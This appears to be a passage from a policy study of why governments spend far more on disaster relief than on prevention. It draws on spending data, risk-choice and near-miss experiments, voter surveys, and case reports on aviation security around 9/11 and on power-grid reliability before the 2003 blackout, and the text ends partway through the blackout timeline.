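The main estimate has a similar weakness, because the government did not assign relief at random. It sent 1.8% more to counties where the president's party had done one percentage point better in the last election. Healy and Malhotra control for that earlier vote, but officials may also have known things about voters' mood that no dataset records. Katrina was an exception. The government paid more than $94.8 billion in relief to the Gulf Coast, yet the Republicans lost heavily in 2006 and 2008, possibly because most news coverage concerned the bungled first response.

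### Where the money went after disasters

Spending records also help show whether disasters lead to protection at all. Between 1985 and 2004, natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year in the United States. The federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, or about $16 on relief for every $1 on preparedness. The next table shows these amounts per person for the three years before each election, in 2008 dollars. It excludes firefighting grants, most of which were related to terrorism.

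| Election | Relief per person | Preparedness per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 |

Relief spending grew almost fourteenfold while preparedness spending fell. Federal emergency officials told Healy and Malhotra that this was partly a reaction to the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew, after which critics focused on the government's failure to help victims. Birkland credits the same two disasters with new state laws on safer building. Both accounts can be right, because state engineers drew different lessons from the disasters than a federal agency under attack for slow payments did.

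When disaster damage in a county rose by 1%, relief spending rose by 0.072% on average. Preparedness spending rose by 0.009%, too small an increase to distinguish from zero, even though official policy until 1995 steered some preparedness money towards places that had just suffered damage.

It is strong evidence that disasters don't routinely bring federal protection to the places they hit. It is weaker evidence about the national response to a great disaster, because the method removes any change that happened everywhere in the same election period. If a hurricane in Louisiana persuaded Congress to strengthen levees all over the country, the effect would hardly show in these figures. Something similar happened in 2006, when 64% of Californian voters approved a $4.1 billion bond for flood control and the official argument in its favour cited Katrina. Experts had been warning about the state's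 levees before the hurricane.

### Where the $15 comes from

Healy and Malhotra also estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of damage, a figure advocates of prevention often quote. They first related the damage in each county to its preparedness spending over the previous two election periods, controlling for relief and earlier damage. A 1% increase in this spending was associated with 0.105% less damage.

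The calculation used national totals to convert percentages into dollars. Damage averaged $47.0 billion in an election period, so 0.105% of it is about $49.4 million. Preparedness spending over two periods averaged $670 million, and 1% of that is $6.7 million. Dividing $49.4 million by $6.7 million gives $7.37 of avoided damage per dollar spent, within a single four-year period.

A levee lasts longer than four years, so they then added up the later savings. They assumed an interest rate of 4% a year, which makes future savings worth less today, and assumed that the works lose 6% of their effect each year. Over four years these come to about 17% and 26%. Each period's saving is therefore the previous one divided by 1.17 × 1.26, and the sum of the whole series is

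7.37 / (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ 15.5,

which they round to about $15.

Much of this depends on the 0.105 estimate, which has a standard error of 0.042. Even if every other assumption is right, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly $3 to $27 of avoided damage per dollar. Preparedness would still pay for itself at the bottom of that range. Counties also choose when to apply for such money, and if they applied when they expected conditions to improve anyway, the estimate would be too high.

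The $15 is an average, and the return on any one project may be very different. If ten projects cost a dollar each, and two of them prevent $70 of damage apiece while the other eight prevent $1.25 apiece, the average is $15, although most of the projects barely cover their cost. If the government has already built the two good ones, the next dollar will prevent only $1.25 of damage. Healy and Malhotra note that a government that does the most urgent work first will get less from its next project than from its earlier ones. They nevertheless use the average to estimate that spending one more dollar per person, $291 million in all, would bring a net gain of about $4.07 billion, and they say that this probably overstates the benefit.

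The average also combines very different kinds of spending. There was no clear sign that money for training and emergency planning reduced damage, which suggests that works such as flood control account for most of the savings. But the damage figures cover only property and crops, so they would not include any lives that training saved.

### Flood insurance

Many households don't insure against floods, even though they bear some of their own losses and don't have to win elections. Healy and Malhotra cite figures showing that only 20% to 27% of households in high-risk flood areas had flood insurance between 1992 and 1997. This suggests that the politics of prevention doesn't fully explain why people wait, although some households may have expected the government to compensate them, as it often does.

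In *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014), Justin Gallagher used records of large floods and insurance policies across the United States to study how flood insurance purchases change after a flood. Purchases jumped in the year after a flood and then declined steadily to their old level. They also rose, by a smaller amount, in communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with places that had.

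Gallagher concluded that the pattern best fits people who update their beliefs sensibly but forget old floods or never hear of them. They resemble the planner of the previous section, except that the planner keeps the whole record, so a flood affects her estimate permanently. Newcomers to a town may know only about floods since they arrived. The television result suggests that news coverage matters too, which makes it hard to separate learning from attention. Better flood records might help in either case, but only if buyers looked at them.

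Insurance is also an imperfect measure of protection. It pays for repairs but does not by itself keep water out, so it is more like relief paid for in advance than hardening.

### What the figures cannot show

None of these studies measures whether a disaster led to anyone becoming safer. New Orleans shows how far protection can lag behind the political response. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's levees. According to Healy and Malhotra, the completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still unfinished when Katrina struck in 2005, forty years after Betsy. A study of congressional attention or new programmes would nonetheless count the response to Betsy as a success.

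Public concern can fade much faster than engineers can build defences. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairs to the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called hurricane protection their top concern. The difference between the two questions exaggerates the drop, and some of the repairs had presumably been made by then. Even so, a government that needed public pressure to finish the work could not have counted on much after two or three years.

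All of these datasets also contain only disasters that left a functioning society to record them. Suppose that 100 societies each suffer their first severe disaster. Ninety survive and build defences, and ten are destroyed. A historian working from the survivors' records will find that defences followed the disaster in 90 cases out of 90. If only ten had survived and built defences, she would find 10 out of 10. Such data can show how survivors respond, but not how likely a society is to survive its first disaster, and collecting more of the same data would not change that.

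## Experiments and surveys on rare risks and near misses

Election and insurance records show what people did about a hazard, but not how they judged it. In an experiment the researcher sets the odds, so she can tell when people treat a risk as smaller than it is. These experiments help explain why protection weakens during quiet years, and why a narrow escape can weaken it further. Surveys help show whether voters want their government to spend money on prevention at all.

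### Risks described and risks experienced

People can learn about a risk by reading the odds, as on a drug leaflet, or by living with it and noticing how often things go wrong. For a long time, psychologists mostly studied choices in which people read the odds. The best-known theory of such choices, prospect theory, holds that people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are. If they always did, we would expect them to spend too much on protection against rare disasters.

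Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, found the opposite when people had to discover the odds for themselves. They gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa a series of choices between two gambles. Half read the payoffs and probabilities. The other half saw two buttons on a screen, and each click drew one outcome from the gamble behind that button. These students could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money, at two cents a point. Twenty-five students in each group faced each choice.

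| Better option on average | Other option | Chose the better option after reading the odds | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
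| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, and the difference was statistically significant in every row except the second. In every row, the students who had sampled chose as if they gave the rare outcome less weight than the students who had read the odds. Psychologists call this the description-experience gap.

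The choice between losing 3 for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32 is the most like buying protection. The certain loss is like an insurance premium, and it is slightly smaller than the gamble's average loss of 3.2. Most students who read the odds chose the certain loss, but most of those who had sampled chose the gamble.

### How much depends on small samples

The simplest explanation is that many students never saw the large loss. They drew a median of 15 times per problem, or about seven times from each button. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a loss has a 48% chance (0.9 to the power 7) of seeing no loss. Across all six problems, 78% of the students saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability implies.

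In the insurance-like problem, 12 of the 25 students who sampled saw the large loss less often than its odds implied, and all 12 took the gamble. Of the other 13, seven (54%) chose the certain loss, compared with 64% of the students who had read the odds. On these figures, small samples account for most of the gap between students who sampled and students who read the odds, although 13 people are too few for a precise estimate.

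Sampling error may not be the only cause. A student who drew seven times and saw one large loss would estimate its chance at 14%, which makes the gamble's average cost about 4.6. Paying 3 to avoid the gamble would then be cheaper on average, yet six of the 13 still gambled. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) argues that people give rare events too little weight even after allowing for sampling error. Fox and Hadar had suggested in 2006 that sampling error explains the gap.

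One possible reason people neglect rare events is that they give more weight to recent experience. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws into an earlier and a later half and used the average payoffs in each half to predict the final choice. The later draws correctly predicted 75% of choices and the earlier ones 59%. If people rely mainly on what they saw last, they will tend to neglect rare events even after long experience, because a rare event probably hasn't happened lately.

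The difference matters for the belief explanation of why societies wait. A student who has never seen the loss is like the careful planner with her flood barrier, who lowers her estimate because she has seen no floods. But the planner gives every year equal weight, so after her first flood, one quiet year lowers her estimate by only about 1%. Meyer (2012), in *Failing to Learn from Experience about Catastrophes*, ran two experiments in which participants could earn money by learning how much to invest in protection against hurricanes. Their investment depended heavily on whether a storm had cost them anything in the period just before. Meyer attributes this to reinforcement learning, in which people repeat whatever recently brought a reward, because protection looks like wasted money in a period without a storm.

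People outside the laboratory also seem to relax quickly after a disaster. Stanford University (2024) describes five surveys of 2,774 residents of Texas and Florida between 2017 and 2022, in which people's sense of their own risk fell as time passed after hurricanes. Flood insurance purchases similarly fall as time passes after a flood.

### When a near miss lowers protection

Experiments suggest that a near miss often makes people less careful. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) proposed that managers and organisations fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes and so feel safer. In one experiment, everyone read the same data on past failures, and those who also read a paragraph about near misses were more willing to take the risk. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk a person feels from the risk she would calculate,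 and a near miss can reduce the felt risk even when she knows the odds.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, asked when a near miss leads to complacency and when to action. Their scenarios involved a cruise, a household facing a hurricane, and an oil rig threatened by a storm. They studied only escapes that depended on chance, not last-minute rescues. Their results therefore apply more directly to a storm that happens to turn away than to an accident like Three Mile Island, where supporters of nuclear power could point to safeguards that had worked.

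In *Close encounters*, Dillon attributes the two reactions to how people interpret the event. People who see a disaster they avoided conclude that they are resilient and do less to protect themselves, while people who see a disaster that almost happened notice their vulnerability and are more likely to act. For example, when a chance arrangement of trees saves a house from a mudslide, the owner may decide either that the house is safe or that only the trees saved it.

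It can be reasonable to worry somewhat less after surviving a storm. Suppose a homeowner thinks the chance that a direct hit would destroy her house is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, so her overall estimate is 30%. If a hurricane hits and the house survives, her estimate should fall to about 24%, because survival is more likely if the house is strong. If the hurricane turns away at the last minute, her estimate should stay at 30%. The storm has not tested the house, so she would be wrong to treat the near miss as evidence that the house is strong. The storm's approach might even make her expect more storms.

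Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, compared three groups facing a hurricane threat. One group learned of an earlier near miss that had done no harm, another learned of one with obvious harmful consequences, and the third learned of none. People who heard about the harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than those in either of the other groups. Hearing about it also made them more optimistic in general, which helped explain their choices, but did not change their general willingness to take risks.

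This is good evidence that signs of harm can prevent complacency. It is weaker evidence that an alarming near miss makes people more careful than they would have been without one, because the main comparison was with a harmless near miss. For a government that hopes a narrow escape will lead to action, the best realistic result may be no loss of caution.

Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that professional risk experts, like members of the public, took fewer precautions after near misses involving floods and hurricanes. Dillon believes that near misses change how dangerous an event seems, rather than how likely people think it is, so giving people better statistics or repeating the probability may not help much.

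Evidence from an actual evacuation is more reassuring. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Dow and Cutter, whose study Dillon summarises, found that this unnecessary evacuation had only a minor effect on people's decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. This is only one pair of storms, but the residents had current forecasts and official advice, which a short written scenario cannot fully reproduce.

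### Personal exposure and public spending

If people learn from experience, we might expect disaster victims to want their government to spend more on preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino (*Ready When the Big One Comes?*, 2021) tested this in an online survey that asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. They measured exposure by asking whether disasters had affected the household in the past ten years, and by matching each person's county to records of injuries and economic damage.

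Neither the exposure people reported nor how likely they thought a future disaster was predicted how they divided the money. The third of respondents who reported the most exposure gave preparedness only 0.6 percentage points more than the third who reported the least. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.3 to 2.5 points, so a large effect is unlikely. Patience was a better predictor, as the most patient respondents gave preparedness about two points more.

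A fixed budget could hide some effects of exposure, because a flood victim who wanted more of both kinds of spending would have no way to show it. But exposure also did not predict support for a proposed flood-control dam, and that question did not make people choose between prevention and relief. The ten-year period could also hide an effect. If a disaster changes people's views for only a year or two, grouping recent victims with those from nine years ago would make the change hard to detect.

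Private decisions seem to respond more to experience. Stanford University's *Personal experience and disaster adaptation* describes a survey about hurricanes in Florida and Texas and another about wildfires in California. In both, bad personal experiences were among the main influences on whether people took or accepted protective measures, such as flood insurance and planned power cuts. Someone can buy insurance after a flood without changing her view of the federal budget. Together, these findings suggest that when a disaster leads to a new law, it is probably not because its victims have become lasting supporters of prevention. An explanation based on officials' attention fits better.

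Bechtel and Mannino suspected that exposure taught people about the hazard but not about the remedies, so they gave a random third of respondents a short passage on preparedness. It said that more investment in preparedness could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion, and that preparedness costs much less than relief. People who read no such information gave preparedness an average of $44.4 million, and those who read the passage gave $5.25 million more, an increase of about 12%. Another third read about forms of disaster relief, which made no significant difference.

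The passage had a similar effect on Republicans and Democrats, and on people with high and low exposure. It had a larger effect on people who cared less about the environment, shifting their answers by $7.6 million, compared with $3.1 million for people who cared more. This is good evidence that some voters underestimate how well preparedness works. The effect is modest, though, given that respondents answered straight after reading that preparedness could have avoided 93% of the cost of a famous disaster. On average, they still gave slightly less than half of the money to preparedness.

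The survey also varied the dam's price. Respondents read that the river flooded once every ten years and that the dam would save about $20 million in a flood. Average support was 6.3 out of 10 when the dam cost $14 million and 6.8 when it cost $2 million. Most people favoured the dam but paid little attention to how its cost compared with its benefit.

### What voters say they want

Bechtel and Mannino's median respondent gave 48% to preparedness, which they stress is significantly below half. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, by Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, treats the same figure as a sign of strong support, because it is far above preparedness's actual share of spending. Both interpretations may be too strong, since we would also expect a nearly even split from people with no firm opinion.

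In their own 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short asked more directly which kind of spending the government should put first, and 69% chose prevention while 20% chose relief. Before the survey mentioned either, 30% of respondents had brought up prevention in their own words and 33% had brought up relief, so the idea of prevention did not come only from the questionnaire.

The pandemic may have raised the level of support. When the researchers repeated some of the questions with 2,104 people in 2023, support for more prevention spending had fallen by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, and support for more relief spending had fallen by 3. Respondents still strongly preferred to put prevention first.

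Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) told respondents how much their own state spent on disaster preparedness and relief, along with the national average and the state's past disaster damage. According to Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, respondents on average wanted about six times the current level of both. This shows that they wanted much more spending on disasters but not a different balance, since multiplying both budgets by six would leave relief as dominant as before.

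Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor also studied state legislators, who wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than preparedness. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, the 2035 Initiative's brief on their research, adds that legislators respond to what they think voters want but are still more willing to spend on relief.

The surveys show that voters value prevention, but not how much they would give up for it or whether it would decide their vote.

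### Would the support survive an election?

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short tested this by asking respondents to rate four imaginary governors seeking re-election. Two had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on either prevention or relief. The other two had declined to increase one or the other. Raising prevention spending helped a governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending. It increased the share of respondents who would definitely vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for relief.

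This conflicts with Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters in real presidential elections rewarded relief but not preparedness. One explanation is that real voters rarely know what an incumbent spent on prevention, whereas the survey respondents were told. That would not easily explain why voters did not reward even the largest prevention projects. Real candidates also take positions on other issues, such as abortion and the economy, and face opponents who may call the spending wasteful. Survey respondents rated corruption as only a middling reason to prefer relief, but the hypothetical governor in the survey had not been accused of it.

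Ballot measures offer a cleaner test, because people vote on the policy itself. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short found 12 state measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with natural disaster prevention. Legislatures had referred 11 of them to voters at general elections, and voters approved nine of those (82%). By comparison, voters approved 75% of all measures that legislatures referred to general elections between 1990 and 2016. With only 11 cases, the true approval rate for prevention measures could plausibly be from about 50% to nearly 100%. Legislators may also have put forward only the measures they expected to pass, sometimes soon after a disaster.

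Shortly before the 2006 election, about 60% of likely voters favoured California's flood-control bond, and 64% voted for it. This was the one case where the researchers could compare polls with a result, and the polls did not exaggerate support. Stated support for prevention can therefore turn into votes when people vote on a specific proposal with a price. There is much less evidence that it does so in elections between candidates, which is how most decisions about prevention reach voters.

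### From individuals to governments and companies

A government or a large company can avoid one of the students' problems by pooling what its members have seen. One person who draws seven times will miss a 10% risk almost half the time. Ten people who each draw seven times and share the results will miss it less than once in a thousand attempts. Near-miss reporting systems pool experience of accidents in a similar way, provided that members report lucky escapes as warnings rather than count them as successes.

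The people who run an organisation may still trust their own experience more than its records. An official who serves for eight years has an 85% chance of never seeing a disaster that strikes once in 50 years on average. Hertwig and colleagues make a similar point about vaccination. Parents read that about one child in 14,000 will have a seizure after the vaccine, but few doctors have ever seen one. By the same reasoning, an experienced manager might worry less about a rare failure than an outsider who has only read the forecast.

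The experiments leave out much of what happens inside an organisation. The students chose alone, and the largest loss was worth 64 cents. Companies have lawyers, insurers and competitors, and the person who pays for a safeguard may not be the one an accident would harm. Dillon leaves open which view would prevail in a group where a near miss had reassured some members and alarmed others. Tinsley attributes organisations' failure to learn from near misses to bad leadership as well as individual psychology, so correcting each manager's judgement might not be enough.

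Pooling records cannot help with a hazard that has never occurred, so a government has only descriptions to work with, such as forecasts, models and arguments. The students took described losses seriously, but they had no reason to doubt the odds on the screen. Experts who warn of an unprecedented disaster can seldom give odds that everyone accepts.

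## Case reports: aviation security after 2001 and power-grid rules after 2003

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, official bodies had described serious weaknesses in airport security and the power grid and proposed remedies, many of which stalled for years. Both cases are documented in enough detail to show who gave the warnings and who resisted them, so studying them can reveal causes that statistics miss. Comparing them is also useful because the hijackers used a method that the security rules did not cover, while the blackout began much as earlier ones had, with power lines touching trees.

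### Aviation: the warnings

On 17 July 1996 TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. Many people suspected a bomb, and eight days later President Clinton announced a commission on aviation safety and security under Vice President Al Gore. FlightGlobal notes that the suspicion was wrong. Investigators eventually concluded that fuel vapour in a tank had ignited.

By then the government had already acted on the bomb theory. According to the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997), the commission delivered its first 20 recommendations on 9 September 1996, and in October Congress appropriated over $400 million for explosives detectors and other security measures. By the following February the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulated airline security, had ordered 54 advanced explosives detectors.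 A disaster can evidently lead to protection against a hazard that didn't cause it, if people believe at the time that it did.

The Gore Commission also wanted changes that required more than money. It asked the FAA to certify the private companies that screened passengers and to require FBI fingerprint checks for airport workers with access to secure areas. It wanted airlines to match checked bags to passengers who had boarded, so that nobody could put a bomb on a flight and stay behind.

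Auditors had known about weak screening for much longer. *Aviation Security* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, describes tests in which screeners missed 13% of guns and other test objects in 1978 and 20% in 1987. At 19 large airports, staff turnover averaged over 125% in the year to April 1999, so few screeners had much experience. At one airport, screeners started at $6.25 an hour, while a fast-food restaurant in the same building paid $7. In a joint test with one of five countries that GAO visited, the foreign screeners found test objects at more than twice the American rate. Most of the five countries paid and trained screeners better, but GAO could not establish whether that explained the difference.

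*Statement Before the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States* (Mead, 2003) describes other weaknesses that were just as plain. In tests at eight major airports in 1998 and 1999, Mead's staff at the Transportation Department's inspectorate got into secure areas in 68% of their attempts and boarded aircraft 117 times.

The broadest warning came from a bipartisan commission on national security led by two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman. In *Testimony of Gary Hart* (2001), given ten days after the attacks, Hart reminded senators that the commission had predicted in September 1999 that Americans would "likely die on American soil, possibly in large numbers". In January 2001 the commission proposed a homeland security agency that would absorb the Customs Service, the Border Patrol and the Coast Guard.

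The final report drew little attention. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Alarms Unheeded* reports that Congress held only about six brief hearings that touched on it, and only half of those dealt with preventing terrorism. Two senators attended the hearing on 3 April 2001. One asked how to win public support for the new agency, and Rudman replied that some experts thought people would never understand the danger "until it happens".

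### Why the proposals stalled

Quiet years and limited attention both contributed to weak aviation security before the 9/11 attacks. The 9/11 Commission's report (2004) found, in its section *Adaptation*, that the FAA worried more about bombs than hijackings, partly because nobody had hijacked a domestic flight in ten years. Passengers were complaining about delays and poor service, so Congress was working on a "passenger bill of rights". The head of the FAA did not routinely review the daily intelligence and was unaware of much of the hijacking information her own intelligence unit held.

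A third cause had more to do with money than with voters or beliefs. Airlines had to provide and pay for passenger screening, and according to Mead they usually gave the work to the lowest bidder. A longtime FAA security official told the 9/11 Commission that the airlines' approach to security rules was to "decry, deny and delay".

The rule on screening companies shows how long this could take. Congress required it in 1996. The FAA gave notice of a rule in early 1997, withdrew the notice in May 1998 and issued another in January 2000. Mead reports that the FAA was ready to publish the final version in the week of 10 September 2001. Public Citizen's *Three Recent FAA Aviation Security Regulations Failed to Adequately Protect Public* accused the agency of weakening three rules that the Gore Commission had recommended and missing Congress's deadlines on two of them. It also noted that the industry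 had given $10.9 million to federal election campaigns between 1997 and 2000. Public Citizen is a campaigning group, and donations do not prove influence. But Mead, who had audited the system for years, also blamed pressure to hold down costs.

Even the equipment that Congress had paid for was little used. The FAA required airlines to scan only the bags of passengers selected by a computer profile, because the airlines feared that scanning more would add to delays. Each machine cost about $1 million plus installation and could screen 125 bags an hour, but Mead's auditors found that most screened between 250 and 750 a day, the equivalent of two to six hours of use. Counting the money spent or the machines delivered would have made passengers look much safer than they were.

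For years the airlines also said that matching bags to passengers on domestic flights would be too expensive and would bring the system to a standstill. After the attacks, the government let them choose between matching and other procedures until there were enough scanners. They chose matching, and the system kept running. Fewer people were flying at the time, which must have helped, but the airlines had probably exaggerated the difficulty. Policymakers therefore learned something from the attacks about how expensive and disruptive protection would be, as well as about the danger.

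### Would the proposals have prevented the attacks?

The earlier proposals would probably not have stopped the hijackers even if they had been fully adopted. Bag matching does nothing against someone willing to die on the same flight as his luggage. Better screeners would have found more forbidden items, but the airlines' guide explicitly allowed knives with blades under four inches. In 1993, officials had rejected a ban on all knives because small blades were hard to detect and more false alarms would have lengthened queues.

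Crews would not have resisted either. After scores of hijackings since the 1960s, they were trained under an FAA-approved strategy to go along with hijackers' demands and land safely. That was sensible advice if hijackers wanted asylum or the release of prisoners. The 9/11 Commission judged that a hardened cockpit door would have made little difference, because crews were trained to comply. When people proposed such doors in early 2001, the chairman of the pilots' union's security committee said he would open one if hijackers had a noose around a flight attendant's neck.

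The Gore Commission had noticed that some terrorists were "not afraid to die", yet its final report did not discuss suicide hijackings. The future threats it discussed were missiles and chemical and biological weapons. The Hart-Rudman Commission was right about the kind of danger, but its forecast covered the next 25 years and did not specify a method of attack. An FAA official could not have worked out from it that small knives should be banned. On the day of the attacks, Rudman thought that adopting all his commission's recommendations "probably wouldn't have made a difference".

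These cases also look clearer now than they did then. The 9/11 Commission's report quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on Pearl Harbor in its chapter *Foresight—and Hindsight*. She observed that a signal is always clear after the event but "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings" beforehand.

### What the attacks changed

Passengers were the first to respond. Those on United Flight 93 learned by telephone that hijackers had flown other planes into buildings, and they attacked their own hijackers about 70 minutes after the first crash in New York. The old advice had depended on a belief about what hijackers wanted, and once passengers no longer held that belief, they changed their behaviour without needing a new law.

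Congress took a little longer. The Senate passed a bill unanimously on 11 October and the House passed a different one on 6 November, according to the legislative history of the U.S. Congress' *Aviation and Transportation Security Act* (2001). Both chambers approved a compromise on 16 November. The main dispute was whether screeners should work for the government or for contractors. PBS (2001) quoted Senator John McCain's complaint that the bill "took too long". President Bush signed it on 19 November, 69 days after the attacks, compared with nearly seventeen months for the Oil Pollution Act.

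Earlier disasters contributed a good deal to the speed of the response. The political scientists Cobb and Primo observed in 2003 that many of the changes were unprecedented in scope, but none of the issues was new to the political agenda. Birkland (2004) likewise argued in *The World Changed Today* that the debates after TWA 800 and the 1988 bombing of Pan Am 103 over Lockerbie had made quick action easier. He also cautioned that a policy window does not automatically produce policy change.

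In the familiar account, a disaster gets an existing proposal passed into law. This fits most of the Aviation and Transportation Security Act, but not its central measure, federal passenger screening. The proposal closest to completion was the FAA's rule on certifying private screening companies. The Transportation Department held the rule back after the attacks, and Congress replaced most of those companies with federal employees. This went well beyond the rule, which the airlines had spent five years delaying. Groups that block a modest reform may therefore face a much stricter one after a disaster.

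The Aviation and Transportation Security Act created the Transportation Security Administration and set a one-year deadline for the move to the new system (Bush, 2001, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). The agency met the deadline by hiring and training more than 60,000 screeners. By 19 November 2002 they were checking passengers and carry-on bags at all but five airports, where contractors could stay under federal supervision. Interim checks on checked bags began sooner. The deadline for these was 18 January 2002, 60 days after the Act was signed, but airlines could meet it by matching bags to passengers (U.S. Senate, *Senate Report 107-293*). Scanning almost all checked bags for explosives took until the end of 2002. The final deadline for reinforced cockpit doors was in April 2003, nearly nineteen months after the attacks.

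In the crisis after the September 11 attacks, Congress merged agencies into the new Department of Homeland Security, but its members would not give up their own oversight powers. The Hart-Rudman Commission had called for one committee in each house to oversee homeland security, and the 9/11 Commission repeated the request, but Congress never made the change. The Annenberg Public Policy Center cites a count of more than 100 committees and subcommittees that claimed authority over the department in 2011–13, more than when Congress created it.

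### Protection against the last attack

Mead described the old security system as built around threats people had already faced. Metal detectors followed the hijackings of the late 1960s and early 1970s. After an airline employee smuggled a gun past security in 1987 and brought down a Pacific Southwest flight, the FAA made crews go through the same checks as passengers. The FAA began developing scanners for checked bags after the Lockerbie bombing.

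Aviation security continued to change in response to attempted attacks. After a man tried to set off a bomb hidden in his shoes in December 2001, passengers began taking off their shoes at security. In August 2006 British police uncovered a plot to use liquid explosives, and the authorities banned most liquids from cabins the same day. A near miss can lead to new protections within hours, at least where officials already have the power to act and other people bear the inconvenience.

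A defence against one attacker can help another. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The reinforced door worked as designed, but the people who wrote the rules for its use had assumed that the dangerous person would be outside the cockpit.

### Was the spending worth it?

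The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart have argued that the United States spent far too much on homeland security after 2001. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), they put the yearly increase in spending since 2001 at about $75 billion. They calculated that to justify this increase, it would have to stop more than 1,600 attacks a year, or more than four a day, like the car bombing attempted in Times Square in 2010.

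Their criticism does not apply to every measure. In a 2008 article on aviation security, they assumed that without the new defences an attack like that of 2001 would kill 3,000 people once every ten years, or 300 a year on average. They credited reinforced cockpit doors with preventing a sixth of those deaths, or 50 a year. The doors cost about $40 million a year, or $800,000 per life saved. They credited armed air marshals with preventing only a sixtieth, or five deaths a year. The marshals cost about $900 million a year, or $180 million per life saved. American regulators commonly accept costs of up to about $10 million per life saved, so on these figures only the doors were worth the money.

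One reply is that a count of lives leaves out most of the damage. Suppose an attack on the same scale would cost $200 billion, including lost business and lost lives. One attack every ten years would then cost an average of $20 billion a year. If the marshals prevented a sixtieth of that loss (about 1.7%), they would save about $333 million a year, still well short of their $900 million cost. They would break even if they prevented 4.5%. Whether the marshals are worth the money therefore depends on a guess about their effectiveness, while the doors look worthwhile under almost any plausible guess.

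Defenders of the spending can also argue that few attacks occurred because security deterred them. Mueller and Stewart's method partly meets this objection, since it calculates how many attacks a measure would have to prevent to justify its cost and doesn't assume that the attacks we see are all that terrorists would have tried. Deterrence is also hard to value because an attacker who gives up on an airliner may bomb a train, in which case airport security has moved some of the harm elsewhere. A legislature persuaded by a disaster to buy protection may still have no good way to decide how much to buy.

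### The power grid before 2003

On 9 November 1965 a protective relay in Ontario, set too low for the power its line was carrying, disconnected the line. The power shifted to neighbouring lines and overloaded them, and about 30 million people in Ontario and the north-eastern United States lost electricity. Congress considered a bill on grid reliability in 1967 but did not pass it. The utilities instead founded what became the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) in 1968. NERC wrote operating standards, but compliance was voluntary and NERC could not fine anyone who ignored them.

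This arrangement suited an industry of local monopolies that had little reason to undercut one another. It looked weaker in the 1990s, when governments opened wholesale electricity markets to competition. A company would then bear the whole cost of its spare capacity or tree trimming, while competitors on the same grid shared the benefit.

Two outages in the western United States in 1996 exposed the problem. In both, heavily loaded lines sagged into trees. The first, on 2 July, cut off about 2 million customers, and the second, on 10 August, about 7.5 million. A panel that NERC itself had appointed called for mandatory standards in 1997, and an advisory task force to the Energy Department did the same in 1998. Much of the industry agreed.

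The proposal failed anyway. The Senate passed a stand-alone reliability bill in 2000, but the House did not take it up. Later versions were part of much larger energy bills, which stalled over other matters, such as oil drilling in an Alaskan wildlife refuge. Unlike the airlines, the utilities had largely stopped resisting, and the obstacle was institutional friction in Congress, as it had been for the oil-spill bills.

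### How the 2003 blackout happened

A joint US-Canada task force set out the sequence of events in its final report of April 2004. The trouble began at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, on a warm but not exceptional August afternoon. Times below are in Eastern Daylight Time.

1. Soon after noon, a computer model that the regional coordinator used to check the grid began giving unreliable results. An analyst corrected the fault but forgot to switch the model's automatic updates back on.
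2. At 1:31 pm a power plant on Lake Erie shut down, so the Cleveland area had to bring in more power over long-distance lines.
3. At 2:14 pm FirstEnergy's alarm software failed. The operators did not notice, and their screens gave them no warning of what followed.
4. Between 3:05 and 3:41 pm three major lines sagged into trees and disconnected. All three were carrying less than their rated limits, but FirstEnergy had let the trees underneath grow too tall.
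5. Their power moved to smaller lines, which overloaded and began to fail one after another.
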